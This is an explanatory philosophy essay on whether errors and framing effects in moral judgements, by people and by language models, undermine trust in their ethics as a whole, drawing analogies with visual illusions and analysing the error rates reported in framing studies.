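# Whether errors in particular moral judgements show that a person's or an AI system's ethics is unreliable as a whole

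## The question and the argument behind it

People sometimes give moral verdicts that are wrong, or that change with the wording of a question when nothing morally important has changed. So do language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, which many people now consult about their own dilemmas. Moral epistemology, the study of how anyone can know or reasonably believe that an act is right or wrong, includes the question of whether such errors count against a person's or model's ethics as a whole or only against the verdicts in which they occur. Since the 1990s, psychologists have also studied the problem experimentally, varying the wording and order of moral dilemmas to see whether people's answers change. AI researchers now run much the same tests on models.

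A runaway trolley is heading for five workmen. A bystander can pull a lever to divert it to a side track, where one man is standing. A questioner asks a woman whether the bystander should pull the lever and save the five, and she says yes. If he had asked whether the bystander should pull the lever and kill the one, she would have said no. In both cases she knows that pulling the lever would save five people and kill one.

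In 1996, Petrinovich and O'Neill reported an experiment that described the same act in terms of either saving or killing. According to Bedke (2026), in *Intuitionism in Ethics*, participants on average slightly agreed with the act under the "save" wording and slightly disagreed with it under the "kill" wording. As Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong point out in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, early studies compared different groups of people. Such studies show that average answers change with the wording, but not that any one person changes her mind. Suppose, though, that one woman agreed with the act under the first wording and disagreed under the second. At least one of her answers is wrong. She has also made hundreds of other moral judgements, such as on a friend's lie or assisted dying, that nobody has tested by rewording the question. Does she have reason to distrust those too?

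The trolley problem may be too famous for its wording to sway a current language model. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026), five frontier models all called it permissible to pull the lever, although the question described this as "killing one to save five" (a wording that mentions both outcomes). Other dilemmas show the pattern better. In *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, Elkins and Chun (2026) gave 16 models 14 dilemmas, each worded once as a proposal that someone should do something and once as a proposal that they should not. One of their examples is a hospital that could override a patient's refusal of treatment. The smallest models rejected most of the proposals in the "should" form and most of the same proposals in the "should not" form. A coherent judge could reject both if she thought the act optional, but Elkins and Chun found almost no response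 that took this view. Human coders confirmed that the instability was real, though the agree-or-disagree format had exaggerated its size. Commercial models were mostly more stable.

The same question then arises about the model's other answers. A single model may be advising a very large number of people on matters that no auditor has tested in both wordings. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) notes that it is unsettled whether rewording changes models' judgements more than people's.

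### Judgement, reliability and justification

A moral judgement is a verdict that an act, a person or a policy is right or wrong, or better or worse than another. A moral intuition is either a moral judgement or an impression that one is true, and it does not rest on conscious inference from other beliefs. The definition covers both because philosophers disagree about what sort of mental state an intuition is. Many of those Bedke surveys compare it to a perceptual appearance, which a person can have without believing it. For example, a convinced consequentialist, who thinks that only outcomes matter, may still find that it seems wrong to take a healthy man's organs to save five patients. Sinnott-Armstrong, whose argument appears below, treats intuitions as beliefs. According to the lecture notes *Framing Effects*, someone may reach an intuition only after careful thought, as long as she does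 not accept it because of an inference.

A faculty is whatever capacity or process produces a class of judgements, as sight produces judgements about colour and distance. The word does not imply a separate moral organ. In a language model, the faculty is whatever the trained network does to get from a question to a judgement.

Epistemologists call a process reliable if it tends to produce true or correct judgements. Psychologists often use the same word for repeatability, the tendency of a test or a person to give the same result twice. A repeatable judgement can still be wrong, and someone who learned as a child that left-handedness is a vice may repeat that verdict consistently for fifty years. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) measured repeatability by asking people twice, six to eight days apart, about the same sacrificial dilemmas, which are imagined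 cases where harming one person would save several. A blog summary of the study (2022) gives a correlation of .66 between the two sets of ratings. On average 49% of ratings changed at least a little, and in 14% of cases a participant held a verdict on one occasion but not the other. When someone gives opposed verdicts on an identical case, at least one must be incorrect, but giving the same verdict each time doesn't show that it is true.

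Consistency is closer to what the two opening examples test. A judge is consistent if she gives the same verdict on cases that do not differ in any morally relevant way. A framing effect is a failure of consistency in which a morally irrelevant difference in how a case is presented, such as its wording, changes the verdict. When the difference is the order of the cases, psychologists call it an order effect. Consistency does not guarantee correctness either. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) trained a small language model to produce arguments that it rated highly itself. The model became more consistent, in that reversing the order of the options changed its verdict in 14.3% of ambiguous dilemmas before training and 6.6% afterwards. But its accuracy at matching fables to their accepted morals fell from 56.5% to 53.4%.

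The remaining terms concern justification, or what a person may reasonably believe. A false belief can be justified if the evidence was misleading. *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?* (Demaree-Cotton, 2014) quotes Sinnott-Armstrong's definitions of two kinds of justification. A belief has inferential justification if it would not be justified unless the believer could infer it from something else she believes. It has non-inferential justification if it would be justified whether or not she could infer it from anything. Both definitions depend on what the believer is able to infer, regardless of whether she actually went through an argument.

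A defeater is information that removes or weakens the justification a belief would otherwise have, even if it is not evidence that the belief is false. A traveller who notices that her timetable is last year's can no longer rely on it to know that the 9.15 still runs, though she has not learned whether it does. If framing effects threaten moral intuitions at all, they do so by removing or weakening the justification for them, without providing evidence about whether, for example, pulling the lever in a trolley case is right.

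### Sinnott-Armstrong's argument

Moral intuitionism is the view that some moral beliefs are justified without being inferred from other beliefs. It goes back to British moral philosophers of the late seventeenth century, but the version that most influences present debates is W. D. Ross's, published in 1930. Ross listed seven basic duties, among them keeping promises, making amends and not harming others, and held that a mature person can see their truth without proof, much as she can with an axiom. Present-day intuitionists differ on where the justification comes from. According to Demaree-Cotton's survey, Tolhurst holds that it comes from a proposition seeming true to someone who has no reason to doubt it, Shafer-Landau from the reliability of the process that produced the belief, and Audi from a certain kind of reflection. None of these views requires moral intuitions to be infallible.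 Intuitionism attracts people because arguments have to start somewhere. If every moral belief needed support from another belief, it is hard to see where the first support would come from, and few people could say what they infer the wrongness of cruelty from.

The best-known attempt to turn moral errors against this view is that of Sinnott-Armstrong (2008), in *Framing Moral Intuitions*. As Demaree-Cotton sets it out, the argument has four premises and a conclusion, which in paraphrase are these:

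1. If people form moral intuitions in circumstances where those intuitions are unreliable, and ought to know it, then the intuitions lack justification unless people can confirm them by inference.
2. Where moral intuitions are subject to framing effects, they are unreliable.
3. Moral intuitions are subject to framing effects in many circumstances.
4. People ought to know that this is so.
5. So in those circumstances moral intuitions lack justification unless people can confirm them by inference.

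Confirmation here means independent support, which a judgement needs once its source is in doubt. Because the first premise includes a clause about what people ought to know, the argument does not apply to everyone. Someone with no access to the psychological evidence has no defeater, however poor her judgement is. The fourth premise applies the argument to anyone who has encountered the research or should have.

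The conclusion leaves open that most moral intuitions are true, and it allows people to have justified moral beliefs. It denies only that an intuition can justify a moral belief unaided. That would refute intuitionism if it held for every intuition, but the conclusion as stated covers only "those circumstances". Sinnott-Armstrong wants to show, as *Framing Effects* quotes him, that "no moral intuitions are justified noninferentially". In a reply to critics in the same volume, he argues for this with a rule about probabilities. Someone who knows the evidence should assign a large probability of error to moral intuitions in general, and should apply that probability to each particular intuition until she has a special reason to put it in a safer class.

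If she finds such a reason, Sinnott-Armstrong holds that her belief is inferentially justified from then on. I think the critics have the stronger argument here.

Ballantyne and Thurow (2013), in *Moral Intuitionism Defeated?*, reply that defeating a defeater restores whatever support a belief had before, and Bedke reports the reply with some sympathy. Demaree-Cotton makes the same point with an example. The belief that framing effects are weak supports the belief that one's intuition about the trolley is justified, but not the intuition itself, since nobody could infer that turning the trolley is wrong from the fact that framing effects are weak.

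Critics also draw the same kind of inference from evidence other than framing effects. Nadelhoffer and Feltz (2008), in *The Actor–Observer Bias and Moral Intuitions*, found that verdicts can depend on whether the person in the story is "you" or somebody else. Sinnott-Armstrong also appeals to self-interest, emotion and widespread disagreement.

### Four steps and three conclusions

The argument has four steps. Someone finds an error, or a pair of verdicts that cannot both be right. She uses such cases to estimate how often errors occur. She then extends the estimate to untested judgements. Finally, she concludes that the rate is too high to trust those judgements without confirmation. Each step can fail even if the other three are sound.

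Judging two cases differently is not an error if the difference between them matters morally. Demaree-Cotton suspects that it does in the experiments that swap "Jim" for "you". A reader who imagines herself at the lever knows things about her own motives and abilities that she does not know about Jim's, and some of them may bear on what the agent should do. A study also fails to show an error in moral judgement if it measured something else. Bedke raises this doubt about Petrinovich and O'Neill, who asked participants whether they approved of an action, not whether it was permissible or wrong.

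Sinnott-Armstrong's second premise is weak because it moves from the existence of framing effects to unreliability without estimating how often framing changes a verdict. An effect can be statistically significant and still change very few verdicts. In Demaree-Cotton's amended version, intuitions are unreliable where framing is sufficiently likely to determine them, meaning that the person would have reached an inconsistent verdict had the frame alone been different. The third premise then needs the same amendment, so that it asserts that framing effects are strong as well as common. That is a claim about measured rates, and Demaree-Cotton objects that Sinnott-Armstrong assumed a large probability of error without deriving it from the studies.

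An error rate may be accurate for trolley cases but differ from the rate for promises or cruelty, in which case it can't be generalised to moral judgement as a whole. People who agree on all the error rates can still disagree about whether they make moral judgement unreliable, because hardly any epistemologist demands perfect reliability and Sinnott-Armstrong declines to name an exact cut-off.

The argument could support any of three conclusions, depending on how far it succeeds. The narrowest is that the woman should stop trusting her answer about the lever. A wider one is that she should doubt all her verdicts of this kind, which might mean those on sacrificial dilemmas or on any case where the considerations are closely balanced. The widest is that her whole faculty of moral judgement is doubtful, including her conviction that torturing a child for fun is wrong.

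These conclusions differ in which beliefs she can still rely on. If only the trolley verdict is in doubt, she can check it against her other moral beliefs. If her whole faculty of moral judgement is in doubt, those beliefs need confirmation too, as does the judgement that started the inquiry, that the choice between the words "kill" and "save" makes no moral difference. Bedke makes a similar point against Joshua Greene and Peter Singer, who use brain-imaging studies to discredit some moral intuitions. Their claim that certain factors are morally irrelevant itself rests on intuition. Anyone who argues for the widest conclusion has to rely on at least one moral judgement, though this does not make the conclusion false.

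Writers on language models also differ in how broad a conclusion they draw. Elkins and Chun conclude that if rewording a question reverses a model's stance, nobody should rely on that model for any high-stakes decision. That is close to the widest conclusion, and it goes further than their tests support. They tested 14 dilemmas and, as they acknowledge, did not examine whether models follow operational instructions. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, varied the presentation of everyday dilemmas while keeping the underlying conflict the same, and found that the instability was concentrated in morally ambiguous cases. Their result fits the middle conclusion better, since it gives much more reason to distrust a model's verdicts on hard cases than on easy ones.

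## Why illusions do not discredit sight

Sight poses a problem for Sinnott-Armstrong's argument. Sight also misleads people in many circumstances, and most adults know it. A straight stick looks bent in water, and two equal lines can look unequal with arrowheads on their ends. Yet hardly anyone thinks that a woman who sees a cup on the table needs independent support to be justified in believing it is there. Either the errors of sight differ in some important way from those of moral judgement, or the existence of errors is not enough to discredit a faculty.

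### Senses that have deceived us

The classic case for distrusting the senses comes from Descartes's *Meditations on First Philosophy* (1641). In the First Meditation, he observes that his senses have sometimes misled him, and adds that it is prudent never to trust completely what has deceived us even once. He qualifies this in the next paragraph, where he says that the errors concern things that are very small or far away, and give him no reason to doubt that he is sitting by the fire in a winter robe, holding a sheet of paper. To doubt those beliefs, he needs reasons that apply to all sensory beliefs. He has often had the same experiences in dreams, and a sufficiently powerful deceiver could have produced every one of them.

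He also wanted foundations for the sciences that nobody could doubt, so he resolved to treat any belief open to the slightest doubt as if it were false. He conceded that his old opinions were still very probable, and he thought this distrust was safe only because he was seeking knowledge, not deciding how to act. Jurors and doctors have to act, so they cannot adopt his standard. If "reliable" meant "never wrong", a single illusion would show that sight is unreliable, but we would still not know how far to trust it.

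In the Sixth Meditation, Descartes gives more examples. Towers that look round from a distance turn out to be square, amputees feel pain in a missing limb, and patients with dropsy (a build-up of fluid in the body) feel thirsty although drinking will harm them. He then explains how such errors happen. A nerve runs from the foot to the brain like a taut cord, and a pull halfway along moves the far end exactly as a pull at the foot would, so the person feels pain in the foot in both cases. That motion in the brain comes from an injured foot far more often than from anything else, so the same mechanism that occasionally produces a false sensation usually produces true ones.

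Descartes concludes that in matters of bodily welfare his senses are right much more often than they are wrong, and that he can correct most of their errors. He can examine an object with several senses, compare what he perceives with what he remembers, and draw on his understanding of what causes the mistakes. His confidence rests on his proof that God exists and is no deceiver, from which he infers that some other faculty could correct any error. Without the proof, he could still check his senses in these ways, but he would have no guarantee that the checks work, and they use the senses too.

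J. L. Austin, an Oxford ordinary-language philosopher, gave a different reply in *Sense and Sensibilia*, lectures published in 1962. He was attacking the argument that, because illusions occur, people never directly perceive material objects, only private impressions or "sense-data". Austin pointed out that talk of deception makes sense only against a general background of not being deceived. To find out that the tower merely looked round, someone has to compare that view with a better one. According to Lawlor (2017), in *Austin on Perception, Knowledge and Meaning*, Austin also held that in good enough conditions there is no sensible question left to ask. Someone who has seen a pig in its pen, prodded it and perhaps run some biological tests has at some point done enough to establish that it is a pig.

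Grant (1956), in *Polar Concepts and Metaphysical Arguments*, had already attacked the kind of argument that Austin's remark about deception could seem to support, that most perceptions must be correct because "deceived" would otherwise have nothing to contrast with. Norman Malcolm had claimed that words such as "vague" and "clear" work in pairs, so calling all words vague would make "vague" meaningless. Grant replied that "vague" would keep its meaning from its other uses, as when someone sees the vague outline of a figure. He also mocked the idea that every established phrase must sometimes apply correctly, since the phrase "honest broker" would then prove that honest brokers exist. Finally, he argued that even if it were meaningless to assert that everyone is always dreaming, people could still meaningfully suppose that they might be.

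These objections still allow a weaker claim, that a person must take some other perception to be correct in order to recognise an error, but one can be enough to correct many errors. If she has passed a square tower a hundred times at a distance and thought it round each time, one close look corrects all hundred judgements. Austin's point therefore implies that we cannot discover by sight that every judgement of sight is false. It does not rule out discovering that most are false, and it has no bearing on errors that nobody has noticed. Similarly, anyone who recognises that the defenders of slavery were wrong relies on a moral judgement, but that does not make it likely that most moral judgements in a slave-owning society were correct.

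### Arrowheads and missing cones

In 1889 Franz Müller-Lyer published a figure of two lines of equal length. One has an ordinary arrowhead at each end, with fins that fold back over the line, and the other has reversed fins that spread outwards beyond its ends. The line with the outward fins looks clearly longer to most people.

A ruler shows that the two lines are equal. Someone using it does not have to compare their lengths by eye. She only has to see which marks line up with the ends of each line, and the fins do little to disturb that judgement. Covering the fins also makes the lines look much the same length.

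Her belief changes after this, but the appearance does not. Mizrahi, in *Does the Method of Cases Rest on a Mistake?*, mentions another appearance that persists after correction. In the McGurk effect, the sight of a speaker's lips changes what a listener hears. Researchers who have studied the effect for years still experience it, though they no longer believe what they seem to hear.

Psychologists disagree about what causes the Müller-Lyer illusion. Richard Gregory proposed that the visual system treats the fins as signs of depth. Folded-back fins resemble the near corner of a building seen from outside, and outward fins resemble the far corner of a room. If two edges cast images of equal size on the retina, the farther one must be longer, so the visual system scales it up. Rogers (2022), in *When is an illusion not an illusion?*, doubts that vision follows such rules and thinks nobody has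 found a satisfactory explanation. Upbringing may play a part. Mizrahi cites a 1963 study of fifteen societies by Segall, Campbell and Herskovits, who found substantial differences in susceptibility to such illusions and attributed them to different habits of visual inference. Amir and Firestone (2025), in *Is Visual Perception WEIRD?*, dispute the cultural explanation, arguing partly that some animals are susceptible too.

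If Gregory is right, the process behind the illusion runs all the time. It makes judgements of size more accurate in rooms and streets, where such corners do indicate depth, and goes wrong mainly in drawings, which contain the cue without the depth. If he is wrong, people can still find out which displays cause the error, even without knowing the mechanism, because experiments show that it grows or shrinks as they alter the fins and largely disappears when they remove them.

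Rogers argues more generally that artificial displays reveal little about normal vision, because the experimenter has removed information that people usually rely on. In an experiment by Irvin Rock, people looked with one eye at nine luminous discs in an otherwise dark room. Many misjudged how far away the discs were, even though they could move their heads from side to side. Yet Rogers and a colleague had earlier found that people can see the shape of a surface correctly when head movement is their only source of information. Rogers concludes that the isolated discs provided too little information.

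Some apparent errors of sight are not errors. In Ted Adelson's drawing of a chequerboard with a shadow across it, a dark square in the light and a light square in the shadow send the same amount of light to the eye, yet viewers see one as dark and the other as light. Rogers thinks the viewers are right, because the squares on a real board would reflect different proportions of the light falling on them, and people need to judge that property. Felin, Koenderink and Krueger (2016), in *Rationality, perception, and the all-seeing eye*, complain that scientists who attribute illusions to their subjects put themselves in the position of an observer who sees everything. This is harmless when the subjects are comparing two drawn lines, which anyone can measure, but moral psychologists have no agreed set of correct answers against which to check people's judgements.

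Colour blindness is a different sort of fault. Normal colour vision compares the responses of three kinds of cone, the receptors in the retina that work in daylight. In red–green deficiency, which affects about one man in twelve of northern European descent, one kind is missing or has an altered sensitivity, and some reds, greens and browns that other people can distinguish look alike. Every red–green judgement depends on those cones. If an eye test shows that a man mistook the colour of his socks because of this deficiency, he has reason to doubt his judgements about the colours of tomatoes and electrical wiring too. He will still get many of them right, because he knows that grass is green and that the top traffic light is red, but he can't rely on how an unfamiliar object looks.

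The chemist John Dalton was in his twenties before he realised that he saw colours differently from most people. In 1792 he noticed that a pink geranium, which looked sky-blue to him by day, looked red by candlelight. He asked his friends about it, and all of them except his brother, who shared his condition, told him that the flower hardly changed. Until then he had no sign that his colour judgements were unusual, because he had nothing to compare them with. We can side with his friends without relying on their number, because people with normal vision can sort samples that look identical to a man like Dalton into the same two piles each time, and an instrument that measures wavelengths confirms that the piles differ.

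Even colour blindness discredits only some of a person's visual judgements. John Dalton, who was colour-blind, could still read, judge distances and tell blue from yellow. His red–green judgements were suspect because they had a shared cause of error, a single fault in his vision that did not affect his other judgements. Moral errors may also be isolated or have a shared cause. Misjudging one oddly worded dilemma may be like falling for an optical illusion. But someone who gives no weight to the suffering of foreigners is likely to go wrong about war, aid and immigration, even if her judgements are consistent with one another.

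### Checking sight by sight

Checking sight with a ruler or an instrument that measures wavelengths still relies on sight, because somebody has to read the result. Thomas Reid, an eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, noticed the general difficulty when he wrote that it would be ridiculous to settle whether a man is honest by asking him. William Alston named the problem in *Epistemic Circularity* (1986). An argument for the reliability of a source is epistemically circular if people can be justified in accepting its premises only by relying on that source. For example, a woman might list a thousand occasions on which she seemed to see a cup and there was a cup, and infer that her sight is reliable. She knows the cups were there only because she looked, so her argument is epistemically circular, though not circular in the usual sense, because its conclusion is not among its premises.

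Alston held that such an argument can still justify its conclusion, provided that sight is in fact reliable. But someone who believes in crystal balls can compile an equally good record by using the ball to check whether its predictions came true. Reid thought that everyone has to start by trusting some faculties without proof. He considered it arbitrary to trust reason while demanding proof that the senses are reliable, since both came "out of the same shop".

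Epistemic circularity is a serious obstacle to proving that sight is reliable, but it matters less to someone who wants to know which displays to distrust. A check on sight can fail even if it relies on sight. The ruler might have given a different length every day, or a shelf cut to the measured length might not have fitted. Alston counted passing such checks as significant support for a source of belief, because a source could easily fail them. Using a ruler also avoids the disputed judgement, since the person judges whether two marks coincide instead of comparing lengths. This won't persuade anyone who doubts all her senses. Similarly, a person who suspects that the word "kill" swayed her can consider a description that leaves it out. She will still be using moral judgement, but not her reaction to that word.

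This way of checking assumes that sight has parts which can fail separately, and philosophers have found it hard to say how to divide it. When a woman judges that one of Müller-Lyer's lines is longer, the process she uses counts as sight, as sight in good light, as comparing lengths by eye, and as comparing lines with arrowheads. Each of these has a different error rate. Philosophers who think justification depends on reliability have to say which rate counts, and Conee and Feldman argued in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism* (1998) that nobody had found a principled way to choose.

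A person's overall error rate in comparing the lengths of lines depends heavily on who chooses the lines. Suppose she compares 1,000 pairs, 900 plain and 100 with arrowheads, and is wrong about 2% of the plain pairs and 90% of the others. She makes 18 errors plus 90, or 10.8% overall. If half the pairs had arrowheads, she would make 10 errors plus 450, or 46%, with the same eyesight. A psychologist studying the illusion would mostly choose pairs with arrowheads, so the result should not be mistaken for the error rate of sight in general. The same caution applies to moral experiments whose designers pick dilemmas because they expect people to waver.

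Hans Reichenbach, who faced a similar problem about probability, recommended using the narrowest class for which there are reliable statistics. On that advice, once someone has measured the error rate for judging lines with arrowheads, it replaces the error rate for sight as a whole when judging such lines. The class must contain more than one judgement, because the error rate for a single judgement is either 0% or 100%, and nobody could tell which without already knowing the right answer. The judge must also be able to recognise which cases belong to the class. This is easy when the lines have arrowheads, but a person may not notice that a phrase has swayed her.

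Sinnott-Armstrong's rule starts with the error rate for moral intuitions in general. Starting with the general rate would be harmless for sight, because that rate is low. But nobody knows the general rate for moral intuitions, and an estimate based on studies of sacrificial dilemmas might be as misleading as an estimate for sight based on the Müller-Lyer illusion.

### Whether moral intuition is like sight

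Several philosophers defend intuition by comparing it with perception. Mizrahi quotes Steven Hales, who argues that if perception gives people initial justification for beliefs about its subject matter, then a sufficiently similar faculty of intuition does too. On Elijah Chudnoff's more detailed account, a perception gives someone knowledge when it appears to her that something is so and she is aware, through her senses, of whatever makes it so. An intuition gives knowledge in the same way, he holds, except that the awareness is intellectual and its object is abstract.

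The comparison between moral intuition and sight is weakest in explaining how each one works. Light travels from a cup to the eye, and physiologists can follow the signal into the brain. Nobody has a similar account of how the wrongness of cruelty makes anyone aware of it. An intuitionist can answer that people know axioms without receiving signals from them, but then she is comparing moral intuition with mathematics instead of sight.

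In *How to Challenge Intuitions Empirically Without Risking Skepticism* (2007), Jonathan Weinberg proposed that a fallible source deserves trust if the people who use it can detect and correct its errors. He wanted to criticise philosophers' use of intuitions without also condemning sight and memory, so he could not simply object that intuitions are fallible. He called a source that meets his condition hopeful and gave four signs of one. In the case of sight, touch and instruments confirm what people see (external corroboration), and repeated looks mostly agree (internal coherence). People can tell when they are using sight near its limits, since distant objects look small and indistinct (detectability of margins). Understanding how sight works also helps to explain when it fails (theoretical illumination).

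Weinberg argued that philosophers' appeals to intuition do badly on this test, especially appeals to intuitions about strange imaginary cases. Little outside the intuitions corroborates them, and a far-fetched case may seem just as clear as a familiar one. Thomas Grundmann replied in *Some Hope for Intuitions* (2010) that a source can provide evidence even if its users cannot correct its errors. He added that if intuitions are reliable, they come close to meeting the test anyway. For instance, if most intuitions are true, a false one will tend to conflict with the others, and people can notice the conflict.

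Grundmann is right that Weinberg's test is too strict as a condition for trusting a source at all. A small child who sees a dog has reason to believe a dog is there, although she knows nothing about correcting visual errors. Theoretical illumination can't be essential either, since people had good reason to trust their eyes long before anyone understood optics. The test is more plausible as advice for people who already know that a source makes mistakes, because they need to tell the bad cases from the good ones. Everyday moral judgements probably do better on it than judgements about philosophers' examples, because people often see the consequences of what they did and hear from those they affected.

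### Thought experiments as illusions

Mizrahi grants the comparison between intuition and perception and uses it against philosophers who treat imaginary cases as evidence. In one of his examples, which comes from Judith Jarvis Thomson, you wake to find that music lovers have kidnapped you and connected an unconscious violinist's circulatory system to yours so that your kidneys can clean his blood. He will die unless you stay connected for nine months. Thomson expects readers to agree that you have no duty to stay connected, and argues from this to a conclusion about abortion. Mizrahi replies that in bad circumstances, intuitive judgements are as unreliable as perceptual ones, and that thought experiments are bad circumstances in much the same way as illusions are. He concludes that people who judge thought experiments by intuition will be wrong more often than not.

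Mizrahi supports the comparison by explaining how illusions arise. In the Penrose triangle, a drawing of a solid object that could not exist, three straight beams appear to join at right angles. On his account, the drawing fools viewers because they unconsciously assume that edges which meet in the drawing also meet in space. Readers of the violinist story similarly fill in what it leaves out. One reader assumes that she could not afford to spend nine months in bed, another assumes that she could, and they may reach opposite verdicts. He sees no principled way for an author to control such assumptions.

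But filling in details does not by itself make an appearance illusory. On the view of perception Mizrahi adopts, people also draw unconscious inferences in ordinary seeing, where they are usually right. The Penrose triangle counts as an illusion because there is independent reason to think the appearance false, and Mizrahi offers no such reason against Thomson's verdict. If two readers imagine different finances, they are judging different cases, and both may be right. The story's author cannot specify everything, but she can add the details that would change the verdict and ask again. Disagreement over a sketchy story is a reason for caution about that story. Mizrahi does not count people's errors, so he has not shown that they get such stories wrong more often than not.

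But suppose he is right. He says his argument concerns only judgements made in bad circumstances, so it doesn't lead to scepticism about perception in general, and he allows that intuition might be reliable in good circumstances. If the violinist and the trolley are moral illusions, then a person's mistakes about them are as weak a guide to her judgement of a friend's lie as her mistakes about Rock's discs are to her ability to cross a lighted room. This reply to the widest conclusion works only if ordinary life differs from the experiments. Lawyers, newspapers and friends also choose whether to describe an act as saving some people or killing others, so the wording that sways people in a laboratory may sway them elsewhere too.

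## How a moral error can be found without an agreed answer key

Psychologists can look for moral errors without knowing the right answers, usually by looking for inconsistency. For example, a woman might approve of pulling a lever when the act is described as saving five people, but condemn it when it is described as killing one. If the two descriptions are morally equivalent, at least one of her verdicts is wrong. McDonald, Graves and colleagues (2021) point out in *Valence framing effects on moral judgments* that this holds even when we cannot tell which verdict is wrong.

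### From conflicting verdicts to an error

Strictly, the woman's two verdicts do not contradict each other, because they are about different stories. She called the act wrong in a story that mentions killing and not wrong in one that mentions saving. Demaree-Cotton assumes that people who make a moral claim commit themselves to the same verdict on every case that differs in no morally relevant way. If the woman judges that turning the trolley is wrong, for instance, her verdict should also cover the case in which somebody reads her the story in a Scottish accent. If wording is as irrelevant as accent, then calling the act wrong in the "kill" version commits her to calling it wrong in the "save" version too, and she denies that it is wrong there.

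Researchers can apply the test directly by giving one person both versions. In *Fallible but improvable* (2026), 1,313 people used a six-point scale to judge five pairs of cases that the researchers considered morally equivalent. The two answers differed in 62% of pairs, and the average difference in those pairs works out at about 1.7 points. The 62% includes single-point differences, such as a move from 5 to 6, which changes how strongly someone holds a view but not which side she takes, so it is not the rate of opposite verdicts.

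More often, researchers give each version to a different group, so they have to infer how many people would have contradicted themselves. Of the articles that McDonald and colleagues collected on one type of framing effect, 86 compared different groups and only 19 tested the same people under both descriptions.

### How many people would change their verdict

Haidt and Baron (1996), in *Social roles and the moral judgment of acts and omissions*, asked people about a man who lies to sell his car. As Demaree-Cotton describes the experiment, a third of the Mazdas made in 1984 break down at 50,000 miles, and Nick is selling a 1984 Mazda that has done 40,000. When Kathy asks which year had the fault, he tells her it was 1983, and she buys the car. Participants rated his behaviour three times, with Kathy as a stranger, an acquaintance and a friend. Half began with the stranger and half with the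 friend. Of those who began with the stranger, 88% rated the lie as worse when Nick told it to a friend, compared with only 66% of those who began with the friend.

Demaree-Cotton subtracts one percentage from the other and concludes that a participant had a 22% chance of answering differently in the other order, but 22% is the lowest figure that fits the results. The following calculation, which is not hers, also gives the highest figure.

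Suppose the two groups are alike, so that each percentage shows how all the participants would have answered in that order. Each person belongs to one of four types, depending on how she would answer in each order. The table shows two ways of dividing 100 people among these types that both fit the results.

| How the person would answer | Fewest changes | Most changes |
|---|---|---|
| Worse to a friend, in both orders | 66 | 54 |
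| Worse to a friend only if the stranger comes first | 22 | 34 |
| Worse to a friend only if the friend comes first | 0 | 12 |
| No worse to a friend, in both orders | 12 | 0 |
| **Total who would change** | **22** | **46** |

People whose answers would change in opposite directions cancel out in the percentages, so there may be many of them even if the two groups differ only slightly. Everyone whose answer would change with the order says "no worse" in exactly one of the orders. Twelve people in 100 give that answer when the stranger comes first and 34 in 100 when the friend does, so at most 46 in 100 would change their answer. In general, if shares a and b of the two groups give a certain answer, the proportion who would change lies between |a − b| and the smaller of a + b and 2 − a − b. For example, if exactly half of each group had said "worse", the proportion could be anywhere from 0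 to 100%.

Demaree-Cotton gets the minimum by assuming that a frame shifts people's answers in only one direction. On her account, people who resist the answer that a frame encourages would also have resisted it under the other frame. This excludes anyone who would say "worse" only if the friend came first. The assumption is a reasonable first guess, but some people probably do answer that way, if only by chance. Even when Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong repeated identical dilemmas, 14% of verdicts changed. The share of Haidt and Baron's participants who would have answered differently is therefore probably above 22%, although the order of the stories would not cause every change.

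The chance that a participant would change her answer also depends on which answer she gave. Suppose that only 22 in 100 would change. All of them say "no worse" when the friend comes first, as do 12 others who would not change. So among participants who began with the friend, one who saw no difference has a 65% chance (22 out of 34) of being someone who would change, and one who saw a difference has no chance. Demaree-Cotton recognises this but uses the average, because people outside a laboratory seldom know which frame has influenced them. That makes sense for an estimate about moral judgement in general, but someone who knows how a question was put to her should use the more specific figure.

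McDonald and colleagues, who include Sinnott-Armstrong, object that the difference between two groups is not the chance that a randomly chosen person's judgement depends on the frame. They add that the subtraction hides differences between people and between types of judgement. For example, a 22% chance of changing might mean that everyone changes their judgement about a fifth of the time or that a fifth of people always do, a possibility Demaree-Cotton raises herself. The table supports their main objection. It also shows that the true proportion can be higher than the difference between groups but not lower, so correcting the mistake can only make moral intuitions look less stable than Demaree-Cotton thought. Most of McDonald and colleagues' own data have the same limitation, though, because they also come from comparisons between groups.

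Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong avoid this limitation by testing the same people under both frames. This lets them count changed answers directly, but a participant who remembers her first answer may repeat it to look consistent.

### From changed verdicts to wrong ones

The chance that someone would change her verdict differs from the chance that the verdict is wrong. Suppose the question about Nick has one right answer for everyone, and the two orders are equally common. If lying to a friend is worse, 12% of participants were wrong in one order and 34% in the other, an average of 23%. If it is no worse, 88% and 66% were wrong, an average of 77%. The results do not show which answer is right, but on these assumptions the average error rate is at least 23%.

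These averages do not depend on how many people would change their answer. Someone who would change is right in one order and wrong in the other, so the 22 to 46 people in every 100 who would change contribute between 11 and 23 percentage points of error. The rest of the error comes from people who would give the wrong answer in both orders. Demaree-Cotton overlooks them when she treats the 78% who would not change as a measure of reliability. She also counts every changeable verdict against reliability, although half of those verdicts are correct.

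### Whether the descriptions are equivalent

If the descriptions in an experiment differ in a morally relevant way, people who give different verdicts may be right both times. Few would claim that the order of the stories affects how bad Nick's lie was, but whether it matters that "Jim" is replaced with "you" is more open to dispute. Demaree-Cotton defends different verdicts in such cases on the ground that readers know more about themselves than about Jim, but one set of results in her survey makes this defence less convincing. In a story used by Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich, someone can save a group of captives by shooting one of them. Among non-philosophers, 19% thought that person was obliged to shoot when the story was about "you" and 53% when it was about "Jim". Among philosophers, the figures were 36% and 9%. If both groups were responding to relevant facts about themselves, those facts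 must have weakened the obligation for non-philosophers and strengthened it for philosophers. That is possible, but it seems at least as likely that one group was reacting to something irrelevant.

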